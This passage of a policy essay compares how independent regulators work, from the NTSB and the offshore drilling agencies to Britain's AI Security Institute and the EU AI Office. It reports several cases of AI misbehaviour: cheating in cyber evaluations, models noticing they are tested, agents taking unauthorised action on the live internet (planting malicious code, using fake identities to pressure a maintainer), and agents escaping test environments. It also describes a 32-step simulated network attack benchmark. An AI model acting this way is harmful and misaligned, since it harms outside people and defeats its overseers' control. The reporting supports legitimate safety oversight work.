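The NTSB's job is easier to define and to judge from outside than the FAA's, which partly explains why some people want a similar board for AI incidents. It investigates why a particular accident happened, and can usually find the answer from wreckage and flight recorders. It publishes its evidence along with its conclusions, so engineers elsewhere can check its reasoning. It can recommend a fire extinguisher without deciding whether airlines should have to pay for it, so it avoids most of the choices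 about winners and losers that Tucker would keep away from independent bodies. There is also good reason to keep this job separate from the regulator's, because if the FAA investigated crashes of aircraft it had certified, it would be tempted to blame the pilots.

The transportation secretary must answer the NTSB's recommendations to the department within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. By the NTSB's own count, recipients adopt more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. This figure is a weak measure of the board's performance, because the board could raise it by asking for less.

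The NTSB's main limit is that its recommendations are not binding. The FAA did not require fire protection in ValuJet's type of cargo hold until 1998, ten years after the board first asked for it. Railways took longer to adopt automatic controls to prevent train collisions. The NTSB recommended them in 1970, Congress required them in 2008 after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

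The board usually starts work after something has gone wrong, so it has less to learn from as major accidents become rarer. It is also less insulated from politics than its statute suggests, since the president dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

The NTSB also depends on companies for expertise. It has only about 400 staff, and it lets manufacturers, airlines and unions supply specialists to its investigations. In 2000 researchers at the policy institute RAND warned that companies expecting lawsuits had a reason to steer the findings. The dependence probably does less harm here than it did at the FAA, because an airline's engineers have good reason to point out a fault that the manufacturer's engineers have played down, and the board writes its conclusions without either of them. No one from a rival company took part when Boeing's unit checked the MAX.

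### One agency for leases, royalties and safety

America's offshore drilling regulator had a more obvious conflict than the FAA did. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, sold companies leases to drill in federal waters, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules. In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The disaster killed 11 people and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026).

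A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up MMS. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that the government apparently believed separating the agency's functions would have made the spill less likely. The theory was that strict safety rules slow drilling, which reduces oil production and revenue, so an agency also responsible for production and revenue would neglect safety.

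MMS had also given people reason to distrust it. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that MMS employees had accepted gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with the companies' staff. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) called the disaster "entirely preventable" and criticised MMS for failing to rein in BP.

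### Agencies that combine regulation with other work

After the spill, the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan tested the theory in *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2012), a doctoral dissertation that later became a book. He began by comparing 144 federal agencies to see whether those with mixed duties generally did worse.

He used ratings that the White House budget office gave to almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He took only the score, from 0 to 100, for whether each programme had achieved its goals, and averaged these scores for each agency, giving larger programmes more weight.

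| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The gap between the mixed agencies and the rest is unlikely to be due to chance alone. After allowing for funding and political leaning, Carrigan found that agencies with mixed duties scored about 9.5 points lower, or a fifth of the average mixed agency's score. The gap was the same size when he compared only agencies within the same department. Combining other kinds of programme was not usually associated with lower scores.

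So far this supports Salazar. But the mixed agencies did both jobs badly, and their regulatory programmes and other programmes scored almost the same, 49.0 and 48.2. If the agencies had neglected regulation for the sake of their other work, their regulatory programmes should have scored worse.

Carrigan then examined whether staff were confused about their goals, as the economic models of vague and multiple missions predict. In government surveys, 29 per cent of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 per cent at the other two types. Accounting for this difference shrank the penalty for mixed duties by only about a seventh.

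He suspects that much of the remainder comes from the difficulty of the work. Legislators may put two tasks in one agency because each depends on the other, and tasks like that are hard to do well however the agencies are organized. If so, the low scores are not evidence that splitting these agencies would improve their performance.

The ratings are an imperfect measure of safety because they record whether programmes met their stated goals, not whether they prevented disasters. The budget office of a Republican president also tended to give higher scores to more conservative agencies. An agency as conservative as the Interior Department could be expected to score about 11 points higher than one as liberal as the Department of Labor, a larger difference than the penalty for mixed duties. Carrigan controlled for this, but it makes the ratings look less neutral. Only 11 agencies did nothing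 but regulate, so he was mostly comparing agencies with mixed duties to agencies that did no regulatory work.

### What happened inside MMS

According to Carrigan's study, the people who designed MMS tried to prevent the supposed conflict between revenue and safety. Before 1982 the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, collected royalties (the government's share of oil and gas income) so badly that it lost several hundred million dollars a year. The interior secretary, James Watt, therefore gave MMS a separate revenue division, which ran mainly from an office near Denver, while most of the offshore division's staff worked along the Gulf coast. In 2008, 56 per cent of the agency's accounting and budget staff were in Colorado and fewer than 1 per cent in Louisiana, where most of the engineers and inspectors worked.

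MMS repeatedly got into trouble over royalty collection, which it should have done well if it had been sacrificing safety to raise money. From 1986 to 2009, congressional auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about revenue and only seven mainly about offshore operations.

The worst misconduct in the 2008 report also took place in the revenue division, among staff who sold the oil and gas that companies delivered in place of cash royalties. Safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from drilling companies, but an employee there gave investigators an explanation unrelated to royalties: "Almost all of our inspectors have worked for oil companies." He said some had known the people they inspected all their lives. Like the FAA, MMS got its expertise from the industry, and reorganising the agency would not have changed where it found inspectors.

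Critics also objected that Congress let MMS pay for part of its offshore work with rent from oil companies. Carrigan thinks the arrangement gave the agency little reason to be lenient. Companies paid rent only on leases that were not yet producing, so approving wells would eventually have reduced it, and Congress fixed in advance how much the agency could keep. The money also helped end a long decline in the offshore division, which lost 38 per cent of its budget after inflation and 22 per cent of its staff between 1983 and 1997, while the revenue division's staff grew by 48 per cent.

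When a House committee summoned MMS to explain failures in revenue collection, the revenue division's budget grew by about $9 million a year more than the offshore division's, in that year and the next. Carrigan takes this as evidence that the two divisions competed for money, which makes it less likely that they worked together to maximise revenue. But competition within a combined agency could also harm safety, since Congress was paying to repair royalty collection while the offshore division shrank. Separate agencies might have protected the safety budget better, though both would still have drawn on the Interior Department's funds.

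The conflict between leasing and safety was more serious. The same division did both jobs, often in the same offices, and Carrigan accepts that this made it possible to put development first. But he attributes the agency's emphasis on development mainly to presidents, Congress and public opinion. *Why Agencies Fail*, a commentary on the spill, similarly argues that MMS did what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up BP's permit. A separate safety agency would have faced pressure from the same politicians. It might still have helped, because politicians who wanted faster drilling would have had to overrule its objections publicly, whereas MMS could settle such disagreements internally.

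Carrigan doubts that conflicting duties explain MMS's failures, though he does not claim that the agency regulated well. Offshore oil spills were at historically low levels until 2010, but he points out that such a record can conceal a growing danger when accidents are rare and extreme. His argument about revenue is convincing. On leasing, he shows that politics mattered a great deal, but he does not rule out that the agency's structure contributed too.

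### The cost of splitting, and the merger of 2026

Salazar's reform recreated a division that the government had abandoned in 1982. Before then, the Bureau of Land Management sold offshore leases and the Geological Survey supervised them. This split caused disputes over jurisdiction and backlogs of applications. A House committee that supported the creation of MMS complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

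The tasks overlap because they concern the same stretch of seabed. The same environmental study may help officials decide whether to offer a lease and what safety conditions to attach, and the geologists who estimate how much oil is there also advise the regulators. Economists would say that doing one of these tasks makes the others easier, which is a reason to keep them in one agency even when their goals conflict.

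The separation within MMS that kept revenue from influencing safety had already kept staff from sharing useful information. When its offshore staff found that a company had misreported its production, they did not pass the corrected figures to the royalty staff, who might not discover the error for years. A 2007 review found that this was partly due to incompatible computer systems. Collecting royalties on land was even harder, because it involved three bureaus, and the data they exchanged were often incomplete or wrong.

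The Interior Department took less than five months to turn the revenue division into a separate office, which opened in October 2010. Separating leasing from safety took until October 2011 because the two were closely connected. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management then handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement safety.

That second separation lasted less than 15 years. In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Revenue collection remains in its own office (Mondaq, *Coming Full Circle*, 2026). The merger therefore restores the combination that Carrigan considered more dangerous, while the two functions that he thought had done each other little harm stay separate.

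The department says the merger will reduce duplication and improve coordination. In Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, the head of an offshore industry association adds that two agencies administering the same statute can cause inconsistencies and delays. This is plausible given what happened before 1982, but the association represents companies that want faster permits. Democrats in Congress have asked the government's auditors to investigate whether the merger removes the "firewall" between development and safety. According to E&E News' *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, the administration also proposes to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 per cent while making the new agency responsible for leasing seabed minerals. The staff cuts could weaken inspections whether or not the bureaus merge.

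In April the Department of the Interior had promised that the merger would involve "no regulatory rollbacks". On 3 August it announced that the new agency was proposing changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, to advance "American Energy Dominance". The old safety bureau could have proposed the same changes, since it also answered to the interior secretary. Salazar had separated safety from leasing but left both under his own office. Watt created MMS, Salazar broke it up and Burgum put most of it back together, each with a single order.

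## Britain's AI Security Institute: a narrower task without legal independence

British ministers have been as free to reorganise the AI Security Institute as America's interior secretary was to reorganise the offshore regulator with a single order. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, to test frontier models and study their risks. Its concerns then ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI altogether. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* contrasts this broad range with the institute's later remit.

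By February 2024 the AI Security Institute had begun testing models before their release, and by May it had more than 30 technical staff, according to its collected progress reports, *Updates on AISI's work*. Late that year, the institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would still study how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

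Kyle told Parliament ten days later that the name reflected priorities the institute had always had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said in a statement that its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025).

The new remit fits Tucker's criteria better than the old one. Almost everyone opposes helping terrorists build a biological weapon, so the public has a settled preference about that risk. People disagree much more about what counts as bias or acceptable speech, so officials who judged a model on either would be making choices about society's values.

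Critics were more worried about what would happen to the excluded subjects. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, The Independent). The AI Now Institute, another research organisation, objected to the shift towards defence and warned that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own.

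Tucker's criteria may justify removing bias from a technical testing body's remit, but not leaving the issue without an effective overseer. Kyle's example of work on bias elsewhere in his department was a funding competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Britain has an equality regulator, but its budget has been frozen since 2012, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

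It is also unclear how much the work narrowed. Since the renaming, the institute has published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, how much AI raises workers' productivity, and why models tell users what they want to hear. These are not obviously security questions. Kyle had said the institute's work "won't change". No statute defines the remit, so nobody can hold the institute to either the broad or the narrow version.

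### Testing by invitation

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament created it or gave it powers. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six systems of AI oversight and points out that the institute cannot make a company disclose information, change a model or delay a release. Companies give it access voluntarily and can stop at any time. If one refuses, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public.

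Rost gives the institute the lowest of four ratings for its ability to correct or halt an AI system, but rates its accountability as adequate, partly because the institute publishes so much. These are one author's judgments, and Rost says other analysts could reasonably disagree about borderline cases.

Voluntary access let the institute start work without waiting for legislation, and a company may show more to testers who cannot punish it than to a regulator who can. But testers who need a company's permission to see its next model have a reason not to offend it, which is one way capture begins. Nobody is required to respond to the institute, whereas the transportation secretary must respond to recommendations from the NTSB, which also cannot make rules.

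The department also promotes the industry. It announced the institute's new name in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and helping the economy grow. A separate unit negotiated the agreement, but Kyle was responsible for both that unit and the institute. This conflict of interest is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's because the institute does not license anything.

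### A simulated attack in 32 steps

A narrow technical task can produce figures that outsiders can follow, as one of the institute's tests, The Last Ones, shows. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. Its designers built in weaknesses and arranged them in a chain of 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

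The model starts with initial access to the network, because the test does not cover breaking in. Testers tell it to attack and let it work by itself, using up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They usually repeat this ten times, then report how many attempts reached the end and how far the model got on average.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July the institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It tested Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which published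 the results (CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Results published (2026) | Completed attacks in 10 attempts | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | July | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 | 17 |

The joint report also says that the most capable closed models, which it does not name, had completed the attack in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

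Ten attempts are too few to tell apart models that perform similarly. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would complete the attack three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more in another quarter. Some of the improvement in the newer version of Mythos Preview may therefore be due to luck. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes progress made in failed attempts.

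The results were still useful to people who defend computer networks. Kimi K3 completed the attack about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though much less reliably. Kimi's developer planned to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, within days. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. Defenders have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published before the Kimi test, estimated that gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

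### What the scores leave out

The simulated network has no staff defending it, and the test does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access, and says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones.

A low score is even harder to interpret. A model with a 20 per cent chance of completing the attack would fail all ten attempts about 11 per cent of the time. More computing might also change the result, since Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. As Rost notes, tests can establish that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Models' behaviour can also distort the results. The institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and Rost cites research in which models could often detect that they were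 being tested.

The test also becomes less useful as models improve. No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, but at least five had by July. The institute has a similar problem with its collection of shorter tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute needs harder tests and is building some with active defenders. But scores on a new test are not directly comparable with scores on the old one, so the public loses a long, consistent series. A central bank's record is easier to follow because an inflation rate of 2 per cent means much the same from one decade to the next.

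The test covers only part of what determines overall safety. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. In the joint evaluation, the testers switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to find out the most they could do. Members of the public use versions with the safeguards on, so the scores do not measure how much help an ordinary criminal could get.

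The scores also do not measure the institute's effect. They rise because companies build more capable models, whether or not the institute makes anyone safer. The UK government says in a factsheet that the institute's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems and help companies decide what to release. That is plausible, but checking it would require knowing which weaknesses the institute reported, what each company did about them, and what it would have done anyway.

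Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

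### Measured against Tucker's three attributes

Tucker expects an independent body to control its policy instruments. The institute has considerable freedom to choose its technical methods, but it has no instrument that binds a company, and Kyle could redefine its remit in a speech.

The institute's chair and director have no protection from removal either. No statute created their posts, so none limits the grounds on which a minister can replace them. The institute also depends on its department for money. A government that disliked its findings could cut its budget or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law, and Rost points out that no other body would take its place.

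In law the institute has none of the three attributes, but in practice it seems freer. It made the July incident public, which embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic, a company that had signed an agreement with the government. In September it reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Its researchers also have professional reputations to protect, which is the motive that Alesina and Tabellini's model relies on. Gilardi and Maggetti's conclusion that a body can be independent in practice without being so in law may well apply. But these publications do not show what would happen if a minister wanted to suppress a result.

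### The promised bill

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Such a law could give the institute, or a new regulator, the right to see a model before release. The government then delayed its consultation. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness complained that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

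By November 2026 Britain still had no AI act. Individual legislators had introduced their own bills, most recently an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses, called for much broader legislation. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee complains that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop the release of dangerous ones, and that the institute "has no statutory power". It wants a single independent regulator to cover AI in every sector. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the regulator would write codes of practice, require companies to be open about their systems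 and impose sanctions. It could also test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones.

The proposal would fill the gap in the institute's powers, but it would create a regulator with a very wide mandate. The report covers discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions about them, as well as the dangers of very powerful systems. An official with a limited number of inspectors would have to decide whether a biased recruitment tool mattered more than a model that could attack computer networks. Tucker would want legislators to make that choice. He would probably also object to committee chair Alex Sobel's remark that the regulator should "set policy". The Commons committee's plan, which leaves the acceptable level of risk to ministers, is closer to his rules.

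Other critics doubt that Britain needs a single AI regulator. At least 13 existing regulators have responsibilities relating to AI. The data protection regulator told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn in *AI & Human Rights* that one body might impose the same rules on very different industries and lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare or legal services. These are good reasons to let the regulators who know each industry oversee how it uses AI. They are weaker arguments against a body that only tests frontier models, because the same model may be used in hospitals, law firms and banks, and none of their regulators can examine it before release.

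The government was due to reply by 14 November. In an article dated three days later, Ludlam and colleagues still described the reply as expected. Sobel had already accused ministers of lacking urgency. According to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, he argued that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving industry only means noticing its dangers late.

### How ministers press independent regulators

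Ministers could still influence a new regulator established by statute. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has its own statutory duties and makes its decisions independently of ministers. In January 2025 its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, left partway through his term, and the government appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. Ministers had recently asked regulators for ideas to increase economic growth. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's mission.

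Other regulators could see that a chair whom ministers considered unhelpful might not finish the term, and the government did not have to overrule any merger decisions to show them this. Voters had elected the government to revive the economy, and it was entitled to tell the authority what it wanted. But changing the authority's objectives would have needed a vote in Parliament, while replacing its chair did not. Scores based on statutes, such as Koop and Hanretty's, could easily miss this kind of pressure.

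Ministers can also influence regulators through legal duties. Under the Deregulation Act 2015, many regulators must consider the desirability of promoting economic growth. In 2024 the government extended this growth duty to the regulators of communications, energy and water. The duty does not specify how much weight growth should get, so regulators can satisfy it in different ways, and ministers can ask them to give growth more weight.

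The growth duty already affects the debate about AI. In June 2026 Lord Harper, a Conservative peer who opposes a single AI regulator, told the House of Lords that existing regulators should apply a set of AI principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The human rights committee also wants its bill to leave companies free to innovate. Parliament could rank safety above growth in an AI regulator's statute, as it ranked the financial regulators' original duties above competitiveness. The regulator would then know which aim came first, but a minister could still persuade its chair to resign.

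## The European AI Office: enforcement inside a body that also promotes the industry

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the companies that make general-purpose models and test the models itself, and a company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine. But the Office is part of the European Commission, the Union's executive. The EU's AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and every mention of the Office in the Act means the Commission, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

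The Commission also proposes EU laws, negotiates trade deals and funds European AI. The AI Office belongs to its technology department, DG CONNECT. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for tech sovereignty, speaks for the Commission both on enforcing the Act and on making Europe less dependent on American technology.

### Who enforces the Act

The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because their models may pose what the AI Act calls systemic risks. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

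National authorities supervise most other uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, and Article 70 of the Act requires them to act independently and impartially. An official who checks a recruitment tool in Lisbon therefore has a legal guarantee of independence that an official testing a frontier model in Brussels lacks. The EU treaties do forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. This should protect the AI Office from a minister who wants leniency for a company at home, but it does not protect the Office from a commissioner worried about a trade deal.

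### From a request to a fine

The Office normally starts by asking for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent, according to RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*.

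If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and ask for access to the model, including its source code.

The Commission can then ask a company to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The article sets no such condition for a request to withdraw a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

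Article 101 lets the Commission fine companies that break the rules, ignore a request or refuse access. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €50 million up to €15 million. Companies can appeal to the EU's courts.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a risk across the Union. Under Article 92 (ai-act-law.eu), such an alert can prompt an evaluation. But the panel cannot order one, so its influence depends on whether the Commission acts on its alerts. America's Atomic Energy Commission had a similar panel, and in 1956 the agency withheld that panel's doubts about the reactor near Detroit.

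### The first requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. As Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week, the Commission asked developers of advanced models how they prevent theft of the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

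According to Euractiv, the law obliges companies to answer the requests, which were titled "Simple request for information", but the Commission has to send a further request before it can fine a company for not answering. A misleading answer can also lead to a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The copyright questions are much easier to follow up. The Act requires each company to publish a summary of its training data, and anyone can check whether it has done so. The Office has to test a company's safeguards to find out whether they work, and according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), its evaluation unit had only 36 people when the powers took effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would lead us to expect the Office to shift its effort towards checking the summaries. Copyright also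 determines how authors and AI companies share the gains from AI, and Tucker would want legislators to settle that kind of question themselves.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said both companies had done so. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, which a duty to report cannot fix. She said formal investigations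 were a possible next step.

### Two jobs without a ranking

The European Commission set up the Office before the AI Act became law, through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The decision first directs the Office to implement and enforce the coming Act. It then lists "additional tasks", including one to "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" that contribute to the Union's competitiveness and growth. The preamble describes promoting AI and addressing its risks as a "twin objective".

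The decision lists enforcement first and calls the other tasks "additional", which may imply that they matter less. But it does not specify what officials should do when enforcement conflicts with them. The Bank of England's statute settles the same problem by making the Bank's support for the government's economic policy "subject to" price stability. A defender of the Office could point out that it is supposed to promote only trustworthy AI, so it need not support a model that breaks the rules. However, the Office also helps write the guidance on what the rules require, and a wish for faster development could influence how strictly it interprets them.

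The Office has none of the three protections Tucker looks for in an independent body. It helps prepare binding decisions, but the Commission makes them. The founding decision gives the Office's head no protection from removal. The Office's officials come from DG CONNECT's existing staff, and its operating money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, through which the Union funds digital technology.

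The promotional work is substantial. By April 2026 the Commission had 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers, and was planning much larger ones (The Brussels Times, *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*). In June it proposed raising Europe's data centre capacity to 65 gigawatts within a decade (The National, *'Making our own choices': EU announces blueprint for technology sovereignty*, 2026). The Office covered both its enforcement and its innovation work when it reported to the Act's advisory forum in November (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

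The Atomic Energy Commission promoted the same reactors it licensed. The EU's conflict is somewhat different, because most leading AI developers are American and the EU mainly wants to help European ones. The European Commission could therefore be too harsh as well as too lenient. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels economics institute, warns that officials might penalise foreign companies in the mistaken belief that this would make Europe less dependent on them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a protectionist decision from a cautious one, because systemic risk is still poorly defined in practice.

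### What the Omnibus delayed and what it added

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Office's powers took effect. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed similar rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

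The law's preamble blames the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission had also promoted the package as a way to cut companies' costs. The pressure to simplify continues, and in November the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, listed simpler rules as part of what Europe needs to catch up (Calea Europeană's *UE are un nou plan de acțiune pentru a alimenta economia europeană*).

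The Omnibus did not postpone the Office's powers over general-purpose models, and national authorities will do most of the enforcement of the rules it did delay. It is therefore weak evidence that the Commission has been lenient with frontier developers. But it does show that an enforcer's independence can achieve little if legislators are willing to change the rules.

The Omnibus also widened the Office's remit, giving it sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Centralising this work makes sense because 27 countries could otherwise reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. But the remit now includes checking that chatbots identify themselves as machines. Since 2 December the Office has also helped to enforce a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people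 without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. Enforcing that ban takes different skills from testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

### Pressure from Washington

The Commission also enforces the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the conduct of dominant platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content. Both laws mostly affect American companies. The American government has demanded concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs, according to Bruegel.

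The Commission has yielded to trade threats before. Bruegel notes that the Commission suspended work on a digital levy in 2021 and weakened a proposed certification scheme for cloud services in 2024. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) recounts that in 2025 it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act after tariff threats. The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly lobbied to delay a penalty against Google because he feared it would upset a trade truce (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*).

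Küsters, in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, found that the Commission's overall activity under the Digital Markets Act rose by 18 per cent after President Trump's inauguration, while formal enforcement decisions fell by 37 per cent. This is consistent with a regulator that stays active but avoids confrontation. But the law was new and formal decisions are rare, so the timing of a few cases could change the 37 per cent figure a lot.

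The Commission has also acted against American companies despite the threats. It fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025 and later fined Google €890 million while new tariffs were looming. Neither case concerned the AI Act. Bruegel, which wants reform, concedes that there was no evidence yet of incorrect enforcement, but adds that a decision not to investigate leaves little trace.

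Bruegel uses a simple game to explain how an independent agency could help. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules, and the United States chooses whether to impose tariffs. Suppose, for illustration, that enforcement gives the EU a payoff of 2 and the United States a payoff of −1, while a trade war gives the EU −5 and the United States −3.

| | United States imposes tariffs | No tariffs |
|---|---|---|
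| EU enforces | EU −3, US −4 | EU 2, US −1 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −3 | EU 0, US 0 |

Tariffs make the United States worse off whatever the EU does, so normally it would not impose them, and the EU would enforce. But suppose the United States convinces the Commission that it will retaliate with tariffs against any enforcement. The Commission then gets −3 if it enforces and 0 if it does not, so it does not enforce. If an agency that the Commission cannot overrule makes the decision, the bottom row of the table, in which the EU does not enforce, is no longer a possible outcome. The United States then gets −4 with tariffs and −1 without them, so it gains nothing by making the threat.

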